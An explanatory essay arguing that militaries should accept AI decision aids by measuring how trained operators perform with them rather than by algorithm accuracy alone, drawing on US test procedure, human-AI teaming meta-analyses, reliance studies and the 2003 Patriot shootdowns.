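# Joint human-machine performance as the acceptance criterion for military AI

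## How a military decides that an AI system is good enough to field

Joint human-machine performance is the measured performance of operators doing a task with an AI system under stated conditions. An acceptance criterion is the result a system must achieve before a military buys or fields it. A military that uses joint performance as its acceptance criterion judges an AI aid by how well trained people do with it, rather than by how often the software alone is right on a test set. "Joint" here refers to an operator and a machine, though in Pentagon usage it normally refers to several armed services acting together.

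Joint human-machine performance is a criterion for systems whose output a person acts on. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) lists several such systems, including software that searches sensor data for threats, identifies and tracks vehicles or people, shows pilots what is around them, or plans routes. A target recognition aid marks a shape in a gunner's sight, and the gunner decides whether to fire. An imagery aid labels a vehicle, and an analyst decides whether to report it. A planning aid proposes a route that a crew may fly or redraw. The list also includes autonomous weapons that may act without human intervention. The criterion does not apply to these, because they have no operator whose results a tester could measure.

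Battle management is the same arrangement on a larger scale. Officers direct aircraft and other forces across a region while software sorts incoming data and suggests actions. The Air Force ran three experiments with such tools in 2025 under the name DASH. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team responsible, said that decision makers were receiving more and more data, and the team wanted to know whether people would reach a limit beyond which a machine had to handle some of it (Osborn, 2026, *Air Force AI Shortens Targeting & Attack*).

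According to the War on the Rocks commentary *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, U.S. Central Command used a language model inside a targeting platform, the Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury. If people reviewed every target in that time, they averaged about forty an hour.

### From requirement to fielding

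The American procedure illustrates the general pattern, and much of it is public. A program begins with a requirement, a written statement of what the system must do. It often includes a threshold, the minimum value the system has to reach. Until late 2025, a council of senior officers validated many of these documents on behalf of all the services. Steve Feinberg, deputy secretary of the Department of War (the newer name for the Department of Defense), ended most of that with a memorandum, *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025). Each service now decides its own requirements, except for the few that the law reserves for joint review.

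The people who run programs have also gained power over requirements. The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* gives portfolio acquisition executives, who each oversee a group of related programs, wider authority over money, requirements and acquisition decisions. Within specified limits, they and their program managers may trade some performance for speed, which means an official who needs a system to pass can also lower the standard it has to meet.

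While a system is being built, the contractor and the program office use developmental testing to find faults and check the product against its specification. For an AI classifier, this mainly means running the software on labeled images and counting errors. The department's research and engineering chief approves the test strategy for the largest programs on a special oversight list. For the other programs on that list, the chief advises the official who makes the acquisition decision.

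The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), an instruction in force since December 2024, requires each service's operational test agency to test a production-representative system with trained operators in realistic conditions. The contractor's employees may take part only to the extent that they would in real missions, so the company can't staff the consoles with its own experts. The agency then judges whether the system is effective and suitable for its mission. For programs on the oversight list, a separate Pentagon official, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, approves the test plan beforehand and writes an independent report afterwards.

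A "milestone decision authority", the official responsible for the program's next step, decides whether to field the system after weighing the test reports against cost, schedule and need. The director has no vote in that decision but does have one binding form of influence, because a major program may not go beyond low-rate production until the director's report on its initial operational test has reached the Secretary and Congress.

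That lever would probably never apply to an imagery aid. In March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made a separate pathway the preferred route for software. A program on this pathway must deliver a first working version within a year of committing funds and new capabilities at least annually after that. A release may get a full initial operational test or only a smaller operational assessment, depending on how important it is to the mission. The test agency decides which, and the director must agree only if the program is on the oversight list.

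Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), which draws on an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that the oversight list shrank from 265 programs to 173 in a year, though some of the programs that left it had finished testing or ended. The list included 15 of roughly 110 efforts on another fast route, the "middle tier" for rapid prototyping and fielding. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the director's office cut from 126 authorized civilian positions to 30, and by September it had recovered only to 45. Hegseth has said openly, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

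GAO found a danger that troops could receive a system with a fault that testers had failed to catch, but no confirmed case of this happening. Its letter to Congress, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), raises the question of whether oversight of middle-tier programs needs an explicit requirement. The Pentagon's AI office, whose duties include guidance on testing AI, is also short of staff. Its Responsible AI division had filled three of ten authorized posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

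The requirement therefore matters more where no outside office is likely to check how well analysts perform with an aid. The best remaining protection is for the requirement to set, before anyone signs the contract, a minimum score that analysts must reach when using the aid.

### Accuracy, misses and false alarms

In an invented example used from here on, an analyst classifies each vehicle in drone imagery as military or civilian. A company offers an AI aid that adds its own label to each vehicle. On a test set of 100 images, the AI alone is right on 90 and the analyst alone on 80.

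Accuracy is the share of all cases that come out right, so the AI's is 90 percent. That one number mixes two kinds of error. A miss is a military vehicle that the AI labels civilian; a false alarm is a civilian vehicle that it labels military. Say that 20 of the 100 vehicles are military. Testers would then lay out the results in a grid, known as a confusion matrix, which might look like this:

| | AI label: military | AI label: civilian | Total |
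|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle is military | 14 (hits) | 6 (misses) | 20 |
| Vehicle is civilian | 4 (false alarms) | 76 (correctly passed over) | 80 |
| Total | 18 | 82 | 100 |

The right answers are 14 plus 76, which makes the 90. Two further measures keep the errors apart:

- Recall is the share of real military vehicles that the AI finds: 14 out of 20, or 70 percent.
- Precision is the share of its "military" labels that are correct: 14 out of 18, or about 78 percent.

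So an AI with 90 percent accuracy can miss three in ten military vehicles. A program that labeled every image "civilian" would score 80 percent on this set, the same as the analyst, even though it would miss every military vehicle.

A classifier of this sort typically computes a score for each vehicle and applies the military label when the score passes a cut-off. With a lower cut-off, the AI misses fewer military vehicles but flags more buses. Suppose the lower setting gives 18 hits, 2 misses and 14 false alarms. Recall rises to 90 percent, but precision drops to about 56 percent and accuracy falls from 90 percent to 84. Whether that is a better product depends on how much harm misses and false alarms each do, and on whether someone later in the process can catch the false alarms. A company that has to meet an accuracy threshold will pick the higher cut-off, whichever is better.

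The mix of cases matters as much as the cut-off. One vehicle in five in the test set is military, but over an ordinary town it might be one in a hundred, or 20 in 2,000. The same AI as in the table would still find 14 of those 20. At the same error rate, however, it would raise 99 false alarms among the 1,980 civilian vehicles, so only about one alarm in eight would be real. Its accuracy would still rise to nearly 95 percent, because almost all the vehicles would be civilian, and those are easier to classify correctly.

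An average can also hide where the errors fall. Brookings' *The testing and explainability challenge facing human-machine teaming* gives the example of an operator who is told that her machine teammate is 90 percent accurate. The machine may work in clear weather and fail every time in poor visibility, with bad weather making up a tenth of the tests. An operator who knew this could stop relying on the machine in fog, but the average alone would naturally lead her to expect it to succeed nine times out of ten there too.

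These points show that a requirement for "90 percent accuracy" alone leaves much unspecified. Counting the AI's errors is still useful, and a careful tester reports recall and precision for each kind of weather and terrain, with a realistic mix of vehicles.

### Two criteria for one product

Algorithm accuracy, the AI's own score on a test set (loosely including recall and precision), became the usual measure for good reasons. According to the National Academies, serious testing of computer vision began only in the early 1980s because data was scarce and there was disagreement over what to measure. Shared image collections largely solved both problems. In ImageNet, the best-known public contest, the organizers kept the test answers secret and scored every entry in the same way. A network called AlexNet won in 2012 with an error rate of 15.3 percent, and in 2015 a later network reached 4.94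 percent on the same data, just under the 5.1 percent reported for people. These scores compare a machine with a person but don't measure how well a person performs when working with the machine.

Suppose a service adopts algorithm accuracy as its criterion for the imagery aid, with a threshold of 85 percent. Testers collect labeled images that the company has never seen, run the software on them and count the correct answers. The aid scores 90 percent and passes. Once the images exist, the test might take an afternoon. Anyone can repeat it, and the company controls nearly everything that affects the result, so the threshold is fair to write into a contract.

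Under a joint-performance criterion, the requirement for the same product might instead be that trained analysts using the aid, on mission imagery and at a normal workload, correctly classify at least a stated share of vehicles. To check this, testers need enough analysts to account for differences between people. They have to train the analysts, seat them at the screens that units will use, give them the real procedure and time limits, and decide what result to compare theirs with. Brookings adds that someone has to record human performance by hand, at considerable expense, whereas software produces its own logs.

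The company could reasonably object that if the service trains its analysts badly, a good classifier fails the test and the company is held responsible for the service's mistake. This objection is strong as a matter of contract law and blame, but much weaker as an argument about fielding, because the service will send the aid to those same badly trained analysts and get the same poor result. A joint result is also harder to learn from. A low score could come from the software, the screen layout, the training or the workload, and the score alone doesn't show which. That is a good reason to keep measuring algorithm accuracy during developmental test, where testers can reject a weak classifier at little expense before it wastes anyone's time. Both sides can agree to take both measurements, but they disagree about which one should decide whether the aid goes to units.

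The Department of Defense already requires trained operators in operational tests, but their presence does not make their performance the acceptance criterion. A test team can run an entire test with analysts present and still report only how often the software's labels were correct, and the requirement being tested may specify nothing else. The department leaves the details for AI-enabled systems to a separate manual.

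In the example, the pair's score cannot be calculated from the AI's score and the analyst's score alone. Suppose the AI gets 10 images wrong and the analyst, working alone, gets a different 20 wrong. If she accepts every AI label, the pair scores 90. If she ignores them all, it scores 80. If she follows the AI whenever it is right and overrules it whenever it is wrong, the pair scores 100. If she chooses the wrong answer at every disagreement, it scores 70, which is worse than either of them alone. If instead the AI's 10 errors are all on images she also gets wrong, the pair can score at most 90 by choosing between their answers, which is no better than the AI alone. Measuring a real pair's score requires a trial with analysts using the system, and in experiments teams have often scored below the better of the two partners.

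## Why an accurate algorithm can make a weaker team

An analyst with an AI aid can help her team by leaving the AI's correct labels alone and by catching its wrong ones. The team's score depends on how often she does each.

Call the AI's accuracy *a*. Of the cases the AI gets right, let *k* be the share in which the team's final answer is also right (*k* for kept). Of the cases the AI gets wrong, let *c* be the share in which the final answer is right (*c* for corrected). Every case falls into one group or the other, so

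joint accuracy = a·k + (1 − a)·c

This holds however the analyst reaches her answers, as long as each case has a right answer and the AI labels every case. In the running example, *a* is 0.90. An analyst who accepts every label has a *k* of 1 and a *c* of 0. An analyst who ignores the AI has a *k* and a *c* of 0.80, if she is equally accurate on the cases the AI gets right and the cases it gets wrong.

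To do at least as well as the AI alone, the analyst has to correct at least as many labels as she spoils. She corrects (1 − a)·c of all cases and spoils a·(1 − k). The team therefore breaks even when (1 − a)·c equals a·(1 − k). For any analyst who spoils at least some labels, the condition for matching or beating the AI is

c / (1 − k) ≥ a / (1 − a)

The right-hand side is the odds that the AI is correct, which for a 90 percent AI is 9. To match the AI's accuracy, the analyst must correct wrong labels at nine times the rate at which she spoils good ones. If she overrules 5 percent of the good labels, she has to correct 45 percent of the wrong ones to get back to 90 percent. If she overrules more than one good label in nine, the team can't reach 90 percent even if she corrects every error.

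| AI accuracy | Correction rate needed, as a multiple of the spoiling rate | Largest share of good labels she can spoil and still break even |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 25% |
| 90% | 9 | 11% |
| 95% | 19 | 5% |
| 99% | 99 | 1% |

So the better the algorithm, the harder it is for the person using it to add anything. That alone doesn't make the team worse, because joint accuracy still rises as the AI improves if *k* and *c* stay fixed and *k* is larger than *c*. But *k* and *c* depend on where the AI's errors fall and on how the analyst reacts to them, and a different algorithm can change both.

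### Two teams with the same components

In Team A, the analyst cannot tell where the AI goes wrong. She corrects 3 of its 10 wrong labels, so *c* is 0.30. She also overrules about 7 of its 90 correct labels, so *k* is 0.92. Joint accuracy is 0.90 × 0.92 + 0.10 × 0.30, or 85.8 percent. The rate at which she corrects wrong labels is 3.75 times the rate at which she overrules correct ones, and it would have to be 9 times for the team to match the AI alone.

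Team B also has an AI that is 90 percent accurate and an analyst who is 80 percent accurate, but this analyst knows that the AI is right on all 80 daytime images and only half of the 20 night images. She accepts the AI's answers on the daytime images and judges the night images herself, getting her usual 80 percent, or 16 of the 20, right. The team therefore gets 96 of the 100 images right.

Testing each AI and each analyst separately would give scores of 90 and 80 for both teams. The ten-point difference between the teams comes from what the second analyst knows about her AI and from the recognizable pattern in its errors. Real error patterns are less clear-cut than a split between day and night.

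Suppose a competitor offers an AI that scores 93 percent but whose errors follow no recognizable pattern. If analysts treat it as Team A's analyst treats hers, the team scores 0.93 × 0.92 + 0.07 × 0.30, or about 87.7 percent. A service that buys on algorithm accuracy would choose this AI and get a team that scores more than eight points below Team B. A model update can cause the same kind of loss in a crew that already works well with its aid.

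More informative scores for the algorithm don't fully solve this. *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (2023) concerns annotators who find faces in video for software to blur. Two AIs with the same F1 score, which combines precision and recall, can give the annotator quite different recommendations. A "zealous" AI marks more possible faces and leaves the annotator to reject the false ones, while a "restrained" AI marks fewer and the annotator has to find the rest.

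### What the pooled experiments found

Teams A and B both show human augmentation, which means that the operator does better with the AI than without it (85.8 against 80 for Team A). Only Team B also shows human-AI synergy, which means that the operator with the AI does better than both the operator alone and the AI alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) looked for both effects in experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. An experiment qualified only if it reported scores for people alone, for the AI alone and for the two together. The review kept 74 of 5,126 papers, and those 74 contained 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, which puts different measures on one scale. A g of about 0.2 is considered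 small and about 0.5 medium.

The combination did better than people alone (g = +0.64, 95 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than whichever partner was better alone (g = −0.23, −0.39 to −0.07). The typical team in these experiments was therefore a Team A.

The result depended heavily on which partner was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (g = +0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). The result also varied by task. In decisions among a fixed set of options, which made up about 85 percent of the effect sizes, the combination did worse than the better partner (g = −0.27). For creating content, the estimate was +0.19, but with only 34 effect sizes it was not reliably different from zero. The imagery aid involves a decision between two labels, and its AI is stronger than its analyst,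 so it falls into the category that showed a loss in both comparisons.

One study in the collection shows the split well, because it used the same design, interface and pool of participants for different tasks, and the AI was 73 percent accurate in each:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

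Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI, and Malone makes the same argument in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*. This is plausible, but the table doesn't prove it. The AI raised people's scores by 14 points on hotel reviews and by only 9 on birds, so the people who were worse at their task gained more. They still scored below the AI because they had started 18 points behind it. Another possible explanation is that people start from their own answer and take advice only some of the time, so they usually score somewhat higher than they would unaided. That gain is enough to beat both the person and the AI working alone if the person was the better of the two, but it is often too small if the AI was better. To choose between these explanations, an experimenter would have to report *k* and *c* for each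 task.

The synergy results also vary widely around the average of −0.23. Chance in the sampling of participants explains only about 2 percent of that variation (I² = 97.7 percent). The rest reflects differences between tasks, people, systems and designs, and the factors that Vaccaro and colleagues examined explain only part of it. The average is therefore a poor predictor of how any particular aid will affect a team's performance.

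Vaccaro and colleagues list other limits. Their sample leaves out tasks that a person or an AI can't do alone. Participants ranged from doctors to students and paid online workers, and some experiments scored accuracy on 500 images while others used 15. The tasks researchers choose may not resemble the ones people do at work. They also found signs of publication bias in the comparison with people alone, though not in the comparison with the better partner. The finding that AI helps people may therefore be somewhat exaggerated.

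The comparison is also slightly biased against the team. The baseline is whichever partner scored higher on average in that experiment, and the higher of two scores is more likely to have been inflated by chance. This bias can't explain a gap as large as the one on hotel reviews, but it may account for a little of the average loss.

In the *Peer Review Information* published by Nature Human Behaviour, an anonymous reviewer of an early draft objected that people insist on human involvement in high-stakes work because they fear rare, serious errors, which average performance doesn't capture. The final paper accepts that a person may be worth keeping if she reduces such errors, even where the AI is more accurate on average.

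Team A shows how this could happen. In the last section's grid, the AI's ten errors were six misses and four false alarms. Suppose the analyst's three corrections are all civilian vehicles that the AI had labeled military, and the seven or so labels she spoils are all military vehicles that she relabels civilian. False alarms fall from four to one, and misses rise from six to about thirteen. Her team is less accurate than the AI, but a commander might well prefer it if a false alarm can get a bus full of people killed, though probably not if the task is to find missile launchers before they fire. The objection is a good reason to count each kind of error separately in a joint test. It doesn't justify using algorithm accuracy as the criterion, because algorithm accuracy also combines the two kinds of error and leaves out the analyst as well.

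### Practice, feedback and newer AI

The experiments in the 2024 analysis are now between three and six years old, and their participants had little chance to improve at the job. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined all 74 papers in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. The typical study gave people one session, no practice trials, a median of 30 cases and no outcome feedback, meaning they weren't told the right answer after each case. An analyst who sees 30 cases with a 90 percent accurate AI meets about three errors. Without feedback she doesn't know which three cases they were, so she can't learn what Team B's analyst knows.

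Ten of the 74 studies gave feedback. Their synergy estimate was slightly positive, at +0.12, against −0.17 for the rest. The difference was 0.34, with an interval that just includes zero (−0.01 to 0.69). The contrast was larger where the AI also explained its output. There the estimate was −0.31 without feedback and +0.30 with it, though the latter came from only 24 effect sizes and had a wide interval. This may help explain why Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall benefit from explanations, because an explanation is hard to use if the operator never learns which explanations went with wrong answers.

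Berger and colleagues rightly call their evidence correlational. None of the 74 studies gave feedback to some people and withheld it from others as an experiment, so the studies with feedback may differ from the rest in other ways. The finding is also hard to apply on duty, where an analyst often won't find out whether the truck she reported was really military. If feedback turns a Team A into a Team B, the training has to supply it, with imagery for which someone already knows the answers.

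Newer AI does not seem to have stopped human-AI teams from doing worse than the better partner alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction in studies from 2022 and 2023 alone, which could have been the start of an improvement. But the same three researchers have since built an automated review that covers only generative AI, and in its October 2026 run, teams again fell short of the better partner (g = −0.35, from 171 effect sizes). Excluding outlying experiments reduces the shortfall to −0.20. People with AI again beat people alone (g = +0.53, from 1,955 effect sizes in 420 papers) (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*).

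This review deserves some caution. AI agents did the searching, reading and extraction, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. Only 54 of its experiments measured the AI alone, while 451 compared the team with people alone, so most of this research can't show whether the team beat the machine. The review also excludes simple classifiers, so it covers few systems like the imagery aid. It is still useful here because it found the same pattern as the earlier set, with almost no overlap in papers. It also suggests that teams do better when the person and the AI handle different parts of the task, as Team B's do when they split day from night. Only three experiments in the 2024 collection had assigned the parts in advance.

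### When the operator supplies the question

Language models add a complication that the identity leaves out. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in which 1,298 people in the United Kingdom worked through medical scenarios. Each person listed the conditions that might be responsible and chose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search.

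When given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases on average. People using the same models identified one in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases, which was worse than the control group. The models alone chose the correct course of action 56.3 percent of the time, while their users did so less than 44.2 percent of the time, which was not statistically different from the control group.

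Bean and colleagues used the conversation transcripts to find where correct answers were lost. A relevant condition came up in only 66 to 73 percent of conversations, depending on the model. Many users had left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the information. Even when the correct condition was suggested, people often failed to include it in their final answer. The models offered 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, about a third of them correct, and users were barely better than chance at picking out the correct ones.

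In the identity, *a* must therefore be the AI's accuracy when the operator uses it. The imagery aid reads the picture itself, so its test accuracy and its accuracy in use can be close if the test images are realistic. With a planning aid or a chat system that answers an officer's typed questions, the officer's wording changes *a* before she accepts or rejects an answer. Scores on medical exam questions didn't predict the failures either. In several cases, a model scored above 80 percent on questions about a condition while its users scored below 20 percent on the matching scenario.

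The three models are now old, and a newer one might ask better questions and lose less accuracy when people use it. The participants were also members of the public with no medical training, but doctors have had a similar problem. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with a language model scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

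### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. In the identity, over-reliance (accepting wrong output) lowers *c*, and under-reliance (rejecting correct output) lowers *k*. One person can do both in the same hour, as Team A's analyst does.

With a 90 percent AI, a one-point fall in *k* lowers the team's accuracy by 0.9 points, while a one-point fall in *c* lowers it by 0.1. Under-reliance therefore reduces accuracy more on average. Public debate about military AI mostly focuses on the opposite problem, an operator who approves whatever the machine proposes. Both concerns can be valid, since the few errors that such an operator approves may be the most harmful. But on a joint test that counts only correct answers, Team A's analyst could raise her team's score from 85.8 to 90 by accepting every label without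 checking it.

A machine's reliability can encourage over-reliance. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more over-reliance errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. An analyst who has seen 200 correct labels in a row has little reason to look hard at the next one. This is the most direct way for a better algorithm to lower *c*.

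The display can add to the problem. Many military aids draw a box or a highlight on the suspected target. Gardony, Okano and colleagues, some of them at the U.S. Army's Soldier Center, summarize earlier research finding that strong visual cues pull attention toward the marked targets and cause people to miss others. If the AI fails to mark a tank, the operator may miss it while looking at the ones it did mark.

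Under-reliance often starts with false alarms. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021) examines software that helps people find mines in sonar images. Engineers set such systems to flag anything doubtful, because a missed mine can sink a ship. This causes false alarms, which can lower the operator's trust in the system. She may then ignore real alarms, so the crew can end up finding fewer mines even though the software detects more.

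In 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this output in favor of their own wrong judgment.

### Trials with military participants

Most of this evidence comes from civilians. Kahn and colleagues say research on how militaries interact with AI is limited, and they call their experiment the first direct evidence on automation bias (their term for over-reliance) in a military population.

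Researchers ran the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to identify each aircraft as friendly or enemy from the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. In most trials, after giving a first answer, they saw a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under, from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

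On the easier images, the cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9.0 percent. When the researchers looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for background and skill, the figures were 8.3 and 18.2 percent. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the source of the advice had been extensively tested (8.5 against 4.6 percent), while the public responded almost the same way to tested and untested sources. This is encouraging for Team B, whose success depends on an analyst acting on what she knows about the aid.

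The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials and the public in 45.1 percent. These figures are harder to trust. They are meant to cover only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But the 236 cadets each had five easier trials and received AI advice in 44 percent of them, which comes to about 519 trials. The percentages are based on 516, so they seem to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who was already right and changed nothing may have been counted as rejecting good advice.

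The experiment has other limits as a guide to fielding. It measured how often people switched, but didn't compare the team's accuracy with the AI's. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random, so it was wrong about half the time, and no service would field such an inaccurate aid. The cadets were students answering a survey for a little course credit, and their median completion time was 12 minutes.

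*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* used a military task to test software that marks possible threats for people searching for dangers under the sea. Participants used the marks reasonably well, but while alert they detected and classified threats no better with the software than without it. Detection with the software held up as they tired, so a tester who ran the trial only in the morning might have missed the software's main benefit. Tired participants also became more confident in their false alarms, which suggests that operators may not know when to doubt themselves.

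In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, people made simulated decisions about lethal force and then received random feedback from an AI. Their accuracy fell by about 20 percent in both experiments. Because the feedback contained no information, they could have ignored it without losing accuracy.

Studies with real soldiers and real weapons tend to be small. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (2003) examined how the reliability of a device that tells friend from foe affects a soldier's decision to shoot. Twelve military police soldiers fired live ammunition while wearing goggles that dimmed their sight to various degrees. The conditions were nearly as realistic as an operational test is meant to be, but twelve soldiers is a small sample to generalize from.

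### From the laboratory to a trained crew

A program manager could fairly argue that none of this applies to her analysts, who have trained for months, will use the aid every day, and care far more about the result than someone paid a few dollars online. Some of the evidence supports her. In the 2026 review, paid online workers benefited less from AI than other participants did. The cadets followed bad advice less often than civilians of the same age, though the study can't show that their training was the cause. If the reanalysis of feedback is right, a crew that practices on imagery with known answers could do much better than the averages.

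Other evidence suggests the opposite. The physicians had years of training, yet most of the gap between their scores and the model's remained when they used it. In more than 95 percent of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision, as with the imagery aid. Daily use could also make a crew worse if analysts stop checking the labels after months of seeing correct ones. Crews on operations also get tired and face an enemy trying to fool both them and the software.

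So the laboratory results are weak evidence that a particular crew will score below its aid, and the algorithm's test score is just as weak as evidence that the crew will match it. A company that cites 90 percent accuracy as evidence of team performance is assuming values for *k* and *c*, usually without having measured either. Testers can measure both in one trial with trained analysts if they record the AI's label and the analyst's final answer for every vehicle.

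## What exactly is being accepted: the model, the machine or the crew with its procedures

A trial with trained analysts gives a score for one combination of software, screen, people and working rules. Before a service accepts anything based on that score, it has to state which of these parts the score covers. If it records only the software's name and version, a unit that later halves its staff or redesigns the screen can still claim to be using an accepted product.

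### Four units that a service could accept

The narrowest thing a military service can accept is the trained model, the file that turns an image into a label. The machine is that model running on its real hardware, with the screen that analysts will use. A service can also accept the machine together with a trained operator, or with a whole crew and its procedures, training and rules for using the AI.

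| Accepted unit | What a pass supports | What would void the pass |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Building the model into a product, for images like those in the test set | Retraining, a new cut-off, a new sensor or a different mix of vehicles |
| Machine | Installing the product, because it labels the right vehicles in time on real equipment | All of the above, plus new hardware, a slower data link or a redesigned screen |
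| Machine with a trained operator | Expecting the measured result from operators trained to the same standard, at the same workload | All of the above, plus shorter training, less experienced operators or more work for each |
| Crew with its procedures | Using the aid on the tested kind of mission, under the tested rules | All of the above, plus new rules for overruling the AI, a lost link to headquarters or a new kind of mission |

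A pass for the crew and its procedures is the most useful to a commander, but also the easiest to invalidate. Once something changes, the old score is no longer enough evidence by itself, and someone has to show that the change made no difference or test again.

The National Academies divide AI into three categories that partly match the model, the machine and the crew with its procedures. An element is an AI component of a larger system, such as a route planner or a target detector, and a user can do little except accept or reject its output. An independent system combines elements with an interface to handle a well-specified problem, and people work with it through fixed protocols. In a joint cognitive system, such as a pilot and an aircraft, a person and a machine pass tasks back and forth, and neither could do the job alone. Testers can check an element in isolation, much as they check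 other software, but for a joint cognitive system they also have to test how the person and the machine work through the task together.

The National Academies class Project Maven, a Pentagon effort that applies AI to imagery, as an independent system, so the imagery aid is probably one too. The aid doesn't meet the strict definition of a joint cognitive system, because the analyst and the AI can each classify vehicles alone. A program office should still test and accept the two together, because the commander acts on the analyst's report. The categories describe how complicated the interaction is, so a simple interaction justifies a simpler trial.

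### One model, several results

Suppose nobody retrains the imagery aid's model, and only the things around it change.

Team B's analyst reached 96 by judging the night images herself. If the company then supplied a display that brightened night images until they looked like daytime ones, she could no longer tell which labels to doubt. The team would get 90 if she accepted them all, even though the company might well have sold the display as an improvement. Training also matters. Without training on where the AI fails, she might have done no better than Team A's analyst, who reached about 86.

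The effect of the cut-off depends on staffing. At the lower cut-off, with its 18 hits and 14 false alarms, the AI alone is right on 84 images. An analyst with one video feed has time to check all 32 alerts. If she rejects 10 of the 14 false alarms and wrongly rejects one real military vehicle, the team gets 93 right. If the unit gives her four feeds, she has no time to check and passes on every alert, so the team gets 84 right.

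| Cut-off | Analyst and working conditions | Right out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Knows about the night errors and can see which images are from the night | 96 |
| Higher | Can't tell night from day, so accepts every label | 90 |
| Higher | Doesn't know where the AI fails and overrules some labels anyway | About 86 |
| Lower | One feed, checks every alert | 93 |
| Lower | Four feeds, passes on every alert | 84 |

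For an analyst who has no time to check alerts, the higher cut-off is more accurate. An analyst who checks every alert at the lower cut-off finds 17 military vehicles, while one who relies on the labels unchecked at the higher cut-off finds 14. Both report four false alarms. A service could therefore accept the lower cut-off for units with one feed per analyst and the higher one for units that are short of people. Each acceptance would have to specify the model version, the cut-off, the display, the number of feeds per analyst and the training course.

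### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

*Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* (Helmer, Boardman et al., 2024) argues that the word "system" should include the people whose actions affect performance. It says that many military systems rely on a person to fix the machine's errors, but testers generally don't check whether people can do this.

The U.S. Army relied on this assumption with Patriot, a ground-based system that classifies objects in the air and launches missiles at them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Patriot's software predated today's machine learning, but its crews, like the imagery analyst, had to notice when the machine's label was wrong.

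Patriot did its main job well. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles and judged eight successful and one probably successful. But American Patriot units made only 11 engagements in the campaign, and the other two destroyed friendly aircraft.

John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, helped to investigate afterwards. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reviews two decades of tests under MANPRINT, the Army's program for fitting equipment to soldiers. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified the objects it tracked. The Army assumed that operators would compensate, but nobody tested whether they could. Early reviews of the human side dealt mainly with controls, displays and symbols, and relied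 heavily on questionnaires and interviews. When tests revealed human errors, officials commonly called them training problems that could be fixed later, but the Army left most of them unfixed.

The crews' training did not cover the known misclassification problem. Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they practiced set routines more than judgment. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Its board of inquiry later called Patriot too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard."

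The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew fired in self-defense. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists a long series of contributing factors:

- The software's criteria for such missiles were very broad, because they covered types from around the world rather than the threat from Iraq.
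- The aircraft's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had a fault that its crew didn't know about.
- The battery had not loaded one of the sets of identification codes.
- Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the Patriot crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.
- The crew had trained on generic threats, with little practice at recognizing false alarms.

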